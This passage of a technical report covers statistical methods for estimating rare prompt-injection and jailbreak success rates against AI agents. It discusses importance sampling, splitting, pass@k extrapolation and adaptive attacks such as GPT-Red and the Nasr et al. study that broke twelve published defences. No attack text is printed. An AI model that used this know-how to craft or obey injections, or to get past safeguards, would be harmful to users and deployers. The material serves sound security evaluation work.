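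The experiment differs greatly from an attack on an AI agent. The models were tiny, the "failure" was a single token that a developer could filter out, and the random strings of independent tokens hardly resembled real text.

### Multilevel splitting

The main alternative to importance sampling divides one rare event into several common ones. It needs a score that shows how close an input comes to causing a failure. If the defence fails once an input has passed levels 1, 2 and 3 of that score, then p is the probability of passing level 1, times the probability of passing level 2 for inputs that passed level 1, times the probability of passing level 3 for inputs that passed level 2. With six levels, each passed by one in ten of the inputs that reach it, p is one in a million.

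Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied an adaptive version to neural networks:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs from p(x) and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level so that the top tenth of the inputs pass it, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Move each copy through many small random changes, accepted at rates that respect p(x), and reject any change that would take it below the current level.
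5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches the point of failure, then multiply the shares that passed.

The amount of computation grows with the number of levels, so estimating a probability of 10^-12 takes about twice as much as estimating one of 10^-6, instead of a million times as much. The procedure would never finish if the defence couldn't fail at all, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running product falls below a chosen minimum and report zero.

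They tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had specified 500 properties for it, and formal verification had shown that 172 of them could be violated and 328 could not. Splitting found violations for all 172. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs missed the 8 rarest, even though it took about three minutes per property, compared with three seconds for splitting. Both methods correctly returned zero for the other 328.

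Splitting doesn't need a proposal distribution, but it depends on the score in a similar way. In the example with the unsuspected region, 10,000 initial draws would have only about a 10% chance of including an input from that region (own calculation). If inputs near the region score no higher than other ordinary inputs, the procedure will move towards the special class instead.

Another difficulty is that text has no obvious equivalent of a small random change. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid this by applying splitting to the activations of Wu and Hilton's models. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit. The random changes follow a distribution fitted to recorded activations, so any mismatch with the real distribution distorts the result.

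On the same benchmark, the splitting estimates were centred closer to the true values than QLD's, which were usually too high, especially for the rarest tokens. But the splitting errors varied more from token to token. QLD did better when the loss punished underestimates severely, while splitting did better on most comparisons that treated overestimates and underestimates about equally. The two importance-sampling methods frequently returned zero for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu object to the original study's adjustment, which hid these zeros by using true probabilities that nobody would have in practice. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero. An estimate of zero from a failed search is particularly dangerous for a security claim, because it looks the same as an estimate of zero from a very safe system.

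### From single tokens to whole answers

Other work from 2026 fixes the input and estimates how often the model's random choice of words produces a harmful answer, rather than how often a random input produces a certain output. A language model generates each token with a known probability, so p(x) for an answer x is the product of those probabilities. This approach requires no assumptions about users or attackers.

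In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) asked how often a model trained on children's stories writes text that is very difficult to read. They sampled from several distributions that favour difficult text to different degrees, then combined the samples to cover the range from ordinary to extreme stories.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied larger models trained to refuse harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most probable next token. When it generated 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. To estimate these small probabilities efficiently, they shifted the model's activations in a direction that makes harmful answers more likely and used this unsafe version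 as the proposal. They also mixed in some of the original model at each token, which guarantees that the proposal can produce every answer the original can.

Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they report measuring probabilities around 10^-4 with 500 samples. But the comparison is weakest at that level, because the reference sample of 10,000 answers would contain only about one harmful answer (own calculation).

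In a later test on a single story prompt, the method gave noisier estimates than plain sampling would have. Liu and colleagues used 14,336 samples per run on the prompt, which had a failure probability of about 1.2 × 10^-5. Over 40 runs, the estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10^-5, compared with an expected 2.9 × 10^-5 for plain sampling with the same number of samples (own calculation). The models and failures differed from those in the original study, and a proposal that suits one problem may be poor for another.

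Liu and colleagues' own method is a form of splitting for text. It generates many answers in parallel, pauses at intervals, and groups the unfinished texts by their activations or by how toxic they already are. It then copies texts in rare groups, drops some from common ones, and adjusts their weights to keep each group's total probability the same. The original model generates all the text, and the estimate is unbiased however the groups are formed. But on that prompt, the best versions were only about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and a version guided by toxicity alone was less than half as efficient as plain sampling.

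Another line of research tries to avoid sampling altogether. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, continue the idea behind QLD. They start with a formula for the input distribution and calculate approximately how each layer of a network transforms it. On networks with four hidden layers, their method beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage grew as events became rarer. These were simple networks with random, untrained weights and normally distributed inputs. The researchers suggest board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as areas where the input distribution could be specified exactly, which is not possible for the emails in an inbox.

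### Nobody knows p(x) for attackers' texts

Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become a form of importance sampling if the weights p(x)/q(x) can be computed. Red teams can often compute q(x). For example, an automated attacker such as PISmith or RL-Hammer is a language model, so its developers can calculate how likely it was to write a particular injection. But no one has a formula for p(x), the probability that this injection would appear among the attacks an agent actually encounters.

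For example, suppose a red team has measured accurately that attack C from the invented system works 80% of the time, but knows only that C's share of all attacks is between one in a million and one in a hundred. C then contributes between 8 × 10^-7 and 8 × 10^-3 to the overall failure probability (own calculation), and making more attempts doesn't narrow that range.

Past attacks might help to estimate how common certain broad types are, but they can't give the probability of a text that no one has written yet. Attackers would also use C more often once they knew it worked. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be inappropriate against an effective adversary, because the inputs that cause failures may have negligible or even zero probability.

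Making the distribution very broad doesn't solve the problem. Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution wide enough to include every input a model might receive after release, as a way to detect models that behave well only during testing. But if such a distribution gives each token of an injection a probability of one in 20 on average, a particular 50-token injection has a probability of about 10^-65 (own calculation). An agent could obey that injection every time and still have a cryptographically small failure probability under this distribution.

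### What a stipulated distribution allows

A red team's estimates regain a definite meaning if it chooses and states a distribution. For instance, it could use a fixed language model, with fixed instructions and settings, to write the injections, following Wu and Hilton's suggestion of defining the inputs with a separate generative model. The model's token probabilities provide p(x), and a version retrained to write more successful injections can serve as q(x). The team can then claim, for example, that an agent obeys an injection from the original model with a probability of 3 in a million. This figure is little evidence about real attackers, but developers could use it to compare versions of an agent or to notice when an update makes it more vulnerable.

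Long texts make the weights unstable, though. If each token independently adds variation with a standard deviation of only 0.2 to the logarithm of p(x)/q(x), the total standard deviation for a 200-token injection is 0.2 × √200, or about 2.8. If the logarithm is normally distributed, about 3,000 weighted draws are then as informative as one unweighted draw (own calculation). The proposal therefore has to stay close to the original generator, which limits how much it can raise the success rate.

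Another option is to divide attacks into types, measure the success rate of each, and let the reader supply each type's share of attacks. The overall rate is then an average weighted by those shares, like p for the invented system. An email provider and a bank could use the same rates with different shares. The overall rate can't be higher than the highest rate of any type, so if valid upper bounds for all types are below 1%, the bound for any mixture of them is too. This result doesn't require p(x) for the types, but the red team still has to choose how to draw attacks within each type, and the bound doesn't cover types it didn't test.

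The team can also fix a single injection and scenario and estimate how often the agent's own randomness leads it to comply. p(x) is known here, at least to a developer with access to the model, so methods like Angell and colleagues' should apply in principle. An agent's run also contains tool results, but their probabilities cancel in the weight if the tools respond to the same actions in the same way under both distributions. The estimate could show whether an injection that failed 500 times has a success probability near 10^-4 or far below it, which matters if the same text will reach a million agents. It would apply only to that exact wording. In Angell and colleagues' experiments, even harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

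## Can results from a few attempts predict the success of many?

An attacker whose injection fails can often try again, so red teams also report success within k attempts, the probability that at least one of k attempts on a scenario succeeds. Measuring this directly takes at least k attempts per scenario, which requires a lot of compute when k is in the thousands. Several methods estimate it from fewer attempts. They can work well when the sample contains many successes, but when it contains none, the data are compatible with almost any estimate.

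### Why the simple formula gives too high a number

For the invented system, the probability of at least one success in k attempts was 1 − (1 − p)^k, because each attempt drew a new attack from the whole distribution. The same formula would work for an attacker who moves to a new, randomly chosen scenario after each attempt. It would not work for an attacker who wants one particular agent to do one particular thing, because that attacker stays in the same scenario, and some scenarios are much harder than others.

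Let θ be the success probability of one attempt in a given scenario, so that p is the average of θ over all scenarios. In that scenario, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − θ)^k. Success within k attempts, averaged over scenarios, is then

S(k) = 1 − E[(1 − θ)^k]

where E stands for the average over scenarios. This is never larger than 1 − (1 − p)^k. Plotted against θ, the curve (1 − θ)^k bends upwards, so its average over several values of θ is at least as high as its value at the average θ. Mathematicians call this Jensen's inequality. The two formulas agree if k is 1 or if θ is the same in every scenario.

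Suppose attempts succeed 20% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half, so the average success rate, p, is 10%. For ten attempts, the simple formula gives 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, but the true probability of at least one success is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^10), or 45%. With more attempts, the simple formula approaches 100%, while the true probability can't exceed 50% (own calculations).

### Two benchmarks with several attempts

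The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within 10 attempts and 63.0% within 100.

These figures come from the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which the security firm Gray Swan built from attacks submitted to a public challenge. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), its creators filtered the submissions with a stricter language-model grader, then took up to five good attacks for each combination of target behaviour and model. This gave 4,700 attacks on 44 behaviours, or about 107 per behaviour (own calculation). Gray Swan tested Claude with attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic published one chart for injections hidden in outside data and another that also includes direct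 attacks by the user, and The Decoder does not specify which chart its figures come from.

Later Claude models resisted nearly all ART attacks, so Anthropic replaced ART with Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark. It follows the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed but has 28 new scenarios in coding, computer use and tool use. The attacker tries to cause harm that can't be undone, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks that worked well across models, about 40 per scenario (own calculation), and measures success within 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

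Anthropic gives results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, alongside its own. The table compares these and the ART figures with what the simple formula predicts from the single-attempt rate (predictions are own calculations):

| Model and benchmark | 1 attempt | k | Simple formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
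| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, IPI | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, IPI | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The simple formula overestimates the success rate in every row, by more than rounding of the single-attempt rates can explain. It also misses differences between models. It predicts nearly the same rate for Opus 4.5 within 10 attempts as for Sol within 15, but the measured rates are 33.6% and 20.0%. Successful attacks on Sol were apparently concentrated in fewer scenarios, though the two benchmarks use different attacks.

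The IPI results for other models within 15 attempts range from 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5 to 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 5.9% and Meta's Muse Spark at 16.5%. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public interfaces, which may include such safeguards. Few developers publish such figures. VentureBeat compared safety documents from four developers and found results for several numbers of attempts only in Anthropic's.

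### Why averages follow power laws

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of the average jailbreak success rate after k attempts fell in proportion to k^−b, where b depended on the model and the type of input. When the success rate is close to 1, its negative logarithm nearly equals the share of prompts still unbroken. That share therefore followed a power law, with each tenfold increase in attempts dividing it by about the same factor.

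This is surprising because the chance that all k attempts on a single prompt fail is (1 − θ)^k, which falls exponentially, faster than any power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* using 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and each prompt did follow its own exponential curve.

The power law comes from averaging over prompts with very different values of θ. After k attempts, prompts with θ well above 1/k have almost certainly been broken, and most of the remaining ones have θ below about 1/k. How fast the average falls therefore depends on how many prompts have such a small θ. For example, if θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − θ)^k is 1/(k + 1), so ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth as many prompts unbroken.

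Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of θ near zero is proportional to θ^(b−1), and that the converse also holds under mild conditions. A small b means that many prompts have tiny values of θ, so the unbroken share falls slowly.

This also explains an exception that Hughes and colleagues found. Success against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law because the attacker could break every prompt within the available number of attempts, so no group of very resistant prompts slowed the rise in average success.

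The result makes extrapolation possible in principle, but predicting success within 10,000 attempts requires knowing how many scenarios have θ near 1 in 10,000. A red team that makes 100 attempts per scenario will usually see no successes in those scenarios.

### SABER

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) present SABER, a method that assumes θ follows a beta distribution. Bayesian analysts also use beta distributions as priors for p, but here Beta(α, β) describes how θ varies from prompt to prompt.

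By the usual updating rule for beta distributions, an attempt that follows j failures also fails with probability (β + j)/(α + β + j). The probability that all N attempts fail is the product of these fractions from j = 0 to N − 1. For large N, it is close to a power law:

1 − S(N) ≈ C × N^−α

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. With α = β = 1, the product is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ and so on, which gives 1/(N + 1), the result for an even spread.

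SABER has three steps:

1. Make n attempts on each prompt and count the successes.
2. Find the α and β that make these counts most probable.
3. Take the share of prompts still unbroken after n attempts and extend it with the power law.

For the last step, the version that usually worked best uses the "anchored" estimator:

S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

The formula starts from the measured unbroken share and takes only the slope α from the fit, so the constant C cancels. For example, if 40% of prompts remain unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.5, the formula predicts that 0.40 × (100/1,000)^0.5, or 13%, will remain unbroken after 1,000 (own calculation). Under this formula, the unbroken share falls faster when α is larger, although one sentence in the paper states the opposite.

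Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the same 159 HarmBench prompts, with three attack methods, two target models and two graders. From 100 attempts per prompt, they predicted the percentage of prompts for which at least one attack would succeed within 1,000 attempts. The mean absolute error over the twelve combinations was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

The baseline treats each prompt's observed success rate as its true θ, so a prompt with no successes in 100 attempts counts as unbreakable. But a prompt with a θ of 0.2% has an 82% chance of no successes in 100 attempts and an 86% chance of at least one in 1,000 (own calculation). The baseline therefore predicts too few successes, while 1 − (1 − p)^k predicts too many. In one combination, the baseline predicted 77% and SABER predicted 89%, when the true figure was 93%. SABER's largest error was 6 points.

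The test also showed why single-attempt success rates aren't enough to rank attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method had a lower success rate than another with one attempt but a higher one with 15.

However, the conditions made prediction easier. Attacks succeeded on between 72% and 100% of prompts within 1,000 attempts, which gave many successes for estimating α, and the prediction extended only to ten times as many attempts. With 40 prompts instead of 159, the mean error rose to 2.9 points. Tests of well-defended agents often have 40 scenarios or fewer, and in most of them no attack succeeds.

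### Straight lines can mislead

A simpler approach is to plot the unbroken share against k on logarithmic axes and extend the line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, list several problems with this. The points on the line all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much less certain than others. Ordinary regression accounts for neither. The curve may also not have reached its final slope.

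Suppose the share of scenarios still unbroken after k attempts is 0.99/k^0.5 + 0.01/k^0.05. A straight line on log-log axes through the values at 1 and 100 attempts predicts that 0.12% of scenarios will remain unbroken after a million. The true share is 0.60%, about five times higher, because the first term dominates at the start but the second is the larger one by then (own calculation). The slower decline makes the system more secure than predicted. BIKE's designers faced the same difficulty with the error floor, where a slower decline made the system less secure than predicted.

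Kazdan and colleagues fit a beta distribution directly to the counts, much as SABER does. They tested this method on mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful requests, with 10,000 recorded attempts per item. Its predictions were the closest to the true values, while straight-line fits sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. An earlier method by Schaeffer and colleagues, which sorts the observed rates into bins, consistently predicted too few successes for large k.

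They also recommend distributing attempts unevenly. The next attempt always goes to the item with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the item with the fewest attempts. This favours hard items because the chance of success within 1,000 attempts depends heavily on whether θ is 0.1% or 0.001%, but hardly at all on whether it is 25% or 75%.

The prediction still assumes that θ follows a beta distribution. If the real values of θ are distributed differently, the prediction can be wrong even with unlimited data. Kazdan and colleagues could not check success rates below about 1 in 10,000, and their method does not cover attackers who learn from earlier attempts.

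### A worked example with Claude Opus 4.5

In the ART figures for Opus 4.5, 66.4% of scenarios remain unbroken after 10 attempts and 37.0% after 100. If the unbroken share follows a power law, the exponent is log₁₀(66.4/37.0), or 0.25. Increasing the attempts tenfold again, to 1,000, would divide the unbroken share by another 1.79, to 21%. On this fit, the attacker would need about 265,000 attempts to break 95% of scenarios (own calculations).

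A line through two points always fits perfectly, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the power law is right. The law fails for a single attempt, where it predicts that an impossible 119% of scenarios stay unbroken. Its long-range predictions are also very sensitive to small errors in the data. If the true share of scenarios broken after 100 attempts were 60% instead of 63%, breaking 95% would take 1.3 million attempts. If it were 66%, it would take 73,000 (own calculations).

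Other models fit the figures about as well or better but give different predictions. One alternative is a beta distribution that matches the rates for 1 and 100 attempts. Another assumes that 37% of scenarios are unbreakable and that attempts in the rest succeed about 7.5% of the time. The results are as follows (own calculations):

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
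|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | not reported |
| Power law | impossible | 33.6% | 63.0% | 79% |
| Beta distribution | 4.7% | 27% | 63.0% | 84% |
| 37% unbreakable | 4.7% | 34% | 63.0% | 63% |

The model with unbreakable scenarios is the crudest but fits best, and it predicts that further attempts of the same kind will break no more scenarios. This may be because ART contains a limited number of attacks. If each of the 100 attempts uses a different attack from a pool of about 107, the attacker has tried nearly all of them, and 63% is close to the share of scenarios in which at least one attack in the pool works. In that case, the flat end of the curve shows only that few untried attacks remain in the benchmark.

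Predicting the rate for 100 attempts from the first two figures would not have worked well either. A beta distribution that matches 4.7% and 33.6% predicts 85% for 100 attempts, which is 22 percentage points too high. This shows that a beta distribution does not describe these figures well, but it is not a fair test of SABER, which uses the counts for each scenario. With no assumption about the distribution of θ, the first two figures are compatible with anything from 61% to 98% for 100 attempts (own calculations).

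The same problem is worse for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two models fit its success rates of 3.1% and 20.0%. In the first, attempts succeed 14% of the time in 22% of scenarios and never in the others. The second uses a beta distribution. For 1,000 attempts with similar attacks, the first model predicts a success rate of 22% and the second predicts 55% (own calculations).

### Extrapolating from the most effective prompts

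In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate over the number of different prompts rather than the number of attempts with the same prompt. For example, a developer who has tested 1,000 injections might want to know how effective the best of a million would be.

The method starts with each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. A prompt can have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 even if it never succeeded in the test. If the behaviour is a specific piece of text, a developer can calculate this probability from the model's token probabilities without waiting for a success.

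The method then uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest values follow one of a few standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern for a transformed version of the elicitation probability, −ln(−ln p). They plot the ten highest transformed values in the sample against the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed each one, fit a straight line, and extend it to rarer prompts.

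Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies the logarithm of the best prompt's success probability by the same factor. Suppose the cutoff for the top 1% of 1,000 injections is a success probability of 10^-6, and the best injection reaches 10^-4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, so the method predicts exponents of about −2.7 for the best of 10,000, −1.8 for the best of 100,000 and −1.2 for the best of a million. That means the best of a million would work about 6.5% of the time, although the best of the original 1,000 works only about once in 10,000 attempts. If the best of the 1,000 had reached only 10^-4.5, the prediction for the best of a million would be 1.3% (own calculations).

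Jones and colleagues tested their extreme-value method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50 (own calculation). A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the transformed values, had an average error of 2.4 on the same scale. It also underestimated the true value, which is the more dangerous mistake, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

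They also predicted the probability of getting at least one unwanted answer from up to 500,000 prompts, each answered once. With samples of 1,000 prompts, the average error was 1.3 on the same scale, or a factor of about 20 (own calculation). This probability could be high even when no single prompt often produced an unwanted answer.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which is easy to calculate but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues generated at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a keyword. Their predictions of the highest elicitation probability were off by 0.17 on average, and were right 75% of the time about when it would exceed one half.

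For AI agents, the small probabilities are themselves hard to measure. An agent can reach the same harmful action through many sequences of reasoning and tool calls, so the probability of any single piece of text is not the probability of the action. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a less compute-intensive alternative to plain repetition. If importance sampling isn't available either, and every injection fails in all 100 attempts, the observed rates are all zero and there is no line to fit.

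The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and that attackers don't adapt. The tests extrapolated by a factor of about a thousand at most. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of prompts because the line on the logarithmic plot would be only slightly longer. But they could not check this, and a line fitted to ten points becomes less reliable the further it extends.

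### When there is nothing to extrapolate from

If no attempt succeeds in any scenario, the methods that rely on counts stop working. A beta distribution fits such a sample better as the distribution's mean approaches zero, whatever the value of α, so the sample can't be used to estimate α. The anchored estimator then becomes 1 − (n/N)^α. For ten times as many attempts, it gives 21% if α is 0.1 and 68% if α is 0.5 (own calculations).

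Suppose a red team makes 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios and none succeeds. The table shows three possible explanations (own calculations):

| Values of θ | Probability that all 8,000 attempts fail | Success within 200 attempts | Success within 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in every scenario | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% in one scenario out of 50, otherwise 0 | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.01% in every scenario | 45% | 2% | 63% |

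The last two explanations make the clean result equally likely and predict the same success rate within 200 attempts. But for an attacker with 10,000 attempts, the first of them predicts a success rate of 2% and the second predicts 63%. Repeating the same test in more scenarios would do little to distinguish them unless some attempts succeeded. Making more attempts per scenario would help, because with 10,000 attempts in each, the last explanation predicts that about 25 of the 40 scenarios will break.

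A few successes may not be enough to predict the success rate over many attempts. In the computer-use test of Claude Opus 5, the successes help estimate θ only in the one scenario that broke, not in the other 13. If θ were 0 in those 13, the share of scenarios broken within 10,000 attempts would be 1 in 14, or 7%. If θ were 0.03% in each of them, that share would be about 95%, yet there would be a 46% chance of all 2,600 attempts on them failing (own calculations).

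n attempts aren't enough to distinguish a θ of exactly zero from one far below 1/n. If θ is one in a million, 200 attempts will all fail 99.98% of the time, but an attacker who can make a million attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (own calculations). If θ is zero, that attacker has no chance. A curve that appears to level off can therefore start rising again at a larger k.

We can still set limits on S(N), the probability of success within N attempts, without assuming a distribution for θ. If N is larger than n, S(N) is at least S(n) and, by Jensen's inequality, at most 1 − (1 − S(n))^(N/n). The simple formula, though a poor prediction, is therefore a valid upper limit as long as the attempts in a scenario are independent and θ stays fixed.

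For the red team with 40 unbroken scenarios, the zero-failure bound on S(200) is 7.2% if the scenarios are a random sample. The upper limit rises to 53% for 2,000 attempts and 98% for 10,000 (own calculations). An attacker who learns from failed attempts can exceed these limits, because θ then rises from one attempt to the next.

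## What does a sample say about an attacker who adapts?

An adaptive attacker looks for the best attack, and a bound on the average success probability does not limit how often that attack succeeds. In published tests, defences that stopped 98% or 99% of an existing set of attacks have stopped fewer than 5% of attacks designed against them. A red team can still measure how much effort the search for such attacks takes and how often it finds something new.

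### From the average to the best attack

Suppose the attacks fall into families, each a technique with many possible wordings. Family i makes up a share wᵢ of the attack distribution and succeeds with probability sᵢ, so the average is p = Σ wᵢsᵢ. No single term can be larger than the sum. If b is an upper bound on p, then

sᵢ ≤ b/wᵢ

This limit is useful for common families but very weak for rare ones. If wᵢ is zero, the family contributes nothing to p, so b doesn't limit its success.

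If 720 attempts, the size of a published test of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, produce no successes, the zero-failure bound is 0.42%. Suppose that one family of attacks succeeds 80% of the time but makes up only 0.1% of the attack distribution, and that all other attacks fail. Each attempt then has a 0.08% chance of success, and the chance that all 720 fail is (1 − 0.0008)^720, or 56%. The bound is correct, because 0.08% is below 0.42%. But an attacker who knows the right family succeeds 80% of the time, about 190 times the bound (own calculations).

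The family's share determines whether testing will find it (own calculations):

| Share of the attack distribution | Probability that 720 attempts all miss | Attempts for a 95% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 370 |
| 0.1% | 56% | 3,700 |
| 0.01% | 94% | 37,000 |
| One in a million | 99.9% | 3.7 million |
| 0 | 100% | no number is enough |

A technique that nobody on the red team has thought of normally has a share of zero. For example, OpenAI began hardening its Atlas browser agent long before launch, but later had to ship a security update because its automated red team found a new class of prompt injections.

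A red team can bound the success rate of the best technique it already knows by testing each known technique separately. If it spreads 720 attempts evenly over 20 techniques and none succeeds, the upper bound on any one technique's success rate is 8%, or 15% if all 20 bounds must hold together with 95% confidence (own calculations). The 15% bound covers the best of the 20 techniques, but it is much looser than the 0.42% bound on their average.

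### Twelve defences that had looked strong

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero. For each one, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work and tuned it. One method trained a language model by trial and error to write attacks, and another repeatedly varied the most promising attacks found so far. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition. The automated attacks gave these results:

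| Type of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | 3 | above 95% for all |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detector | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| Check based on a secret the attacker doesn't know | 2 | over 80% and 95% |

Three of the defences were also tested on the fixed attacks of a public benchmark. The two that alter the prompt let through as few as 1% of those attacks, and the third, a model trained to ignore injections, let through 2%. Against adaptive attacks, all three failed more than 95% of the time.

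Knowing how the defence worked helped, but was often unnecessary. Against one of the defences that rely on a secret, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no such knowledge and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

These rates don't estimate how often real attacks succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a large computing budget and, when the defence was a detector, its confidence score after each try. They tested whether a determined attacker could break a defence at all, and deliberately set aside how hard it was. They also chose the defences to cover a range of approaches. Even if the twelve had been a random sample, up to 22% of comparable defences might withstand the same attacks (own calculation). Still, the results make a near-zero success rate on a fixed set of attacks very weak evidence of security. In their view, the most an evaluator can do is try hard to break a defence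 and fail.

NIST's experiment with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which the success rate rose from 11% to 81%, also tested whether the new attacks worked in other environments. The red team developed them in a simulated workplace, and they also succeeded in the travel, banking and Slack environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the particular environment. The model resisted the older attacks better than its predecessor did, but that improvement didn't carry over to attacks written for it.

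Repeating a fixed attack is a more limited form of persistence than adapting it. In NIST's test, trying each attack 25 times raised the average success rate only from 57% to 80%. Some goals must have been much harder than average, and a redesigned attack might work better against those than another 25 tries.

### Attacks that work in one direction

Participants in the public competition could revise their attacks after seeing how the agent reacted. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so participants showed no sign of running out of working attacks. Participants broke even Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, in 13 of 37 scenarios. For several models, the success rate rose between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone found an effective technique and reused it. A test of those models that ended after 4,000 attempts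 would have underestimated the later success rate.

The organisers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The attacks that had originally broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5. A red team that used only these attacks would have seen no successes against Opus 4.5, even though people had already broken it in 13 scenarios. The 44 replayed attacks from Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks collected from weaker models are therefore a poor test of a stronger one.

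### An automated attacker

OpenAI has trained a language model, GPT-Red, to do this kind of search (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). It learned to attack a group of other models while those models learned to resist. GPT-Red may change one tool result or a few unprivileged files. It sends a draft attack to the target, sees the response, and revises the draft before submitting a final version.

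OpenAI tested GPT-Red in a replica of the public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target and scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper. The 13% was a fair measure of what the participants had achieved, but as an estimate of the model's vulnerability it would have been too low by a factor of more than six. The comparison doesn't show that GPT-Red is always the better attacker, because Wallace and colleagues point out that people may find kinds of attack it does not consider, and the human participants had divided their effort among many models.

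Learning between attempts accounts for part of the difference. In a separate experiment, Wallace and colleagues gave an attacker the same number of queries either as independent tries or as a sequence with feedback. The attacker broke the target in more cases with the sequence, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The results for that model depend heavily on where the attacks come from:

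| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from the competition, replayed | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's new attacks in the replica of the competition | below 4% of attempts |
| Strong attacks, task sets and domains held out of training | between 11% and just under 50% |

The last row is 100% minus the reported defence rates (own calculation) and may include some grading errors. The 0% means little by itself, because GPT-Red found attacks that worked in the same kind of scenario where every human attack failed.

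The 0.05% covers only direct injections, which arrive in a message from the user or another less trusted part of the conversation and try to override higher-priority instructions. An instruction hidden in an email or a web page is a different threat. GPT-5.6 Sol had also trained on attacks from the same attacker, GPT-Red, so the result is similar to a retest after a fix. It shows that the training worked against GPT-Red, but a different attacker might do better.

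### Do real attackers have this much access?

A developer can object that these experiments give the attacker too many advantages. Participants in the competition saw the whole conversation before the injection and knew which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn rather than the frequency of successful attacks in practice. GPT-Red often even had access to the probabilities the target assigned to its words. Wallace and colleagues note that their replica of the competition also left out system-level safeguards, which inflates the success rates.

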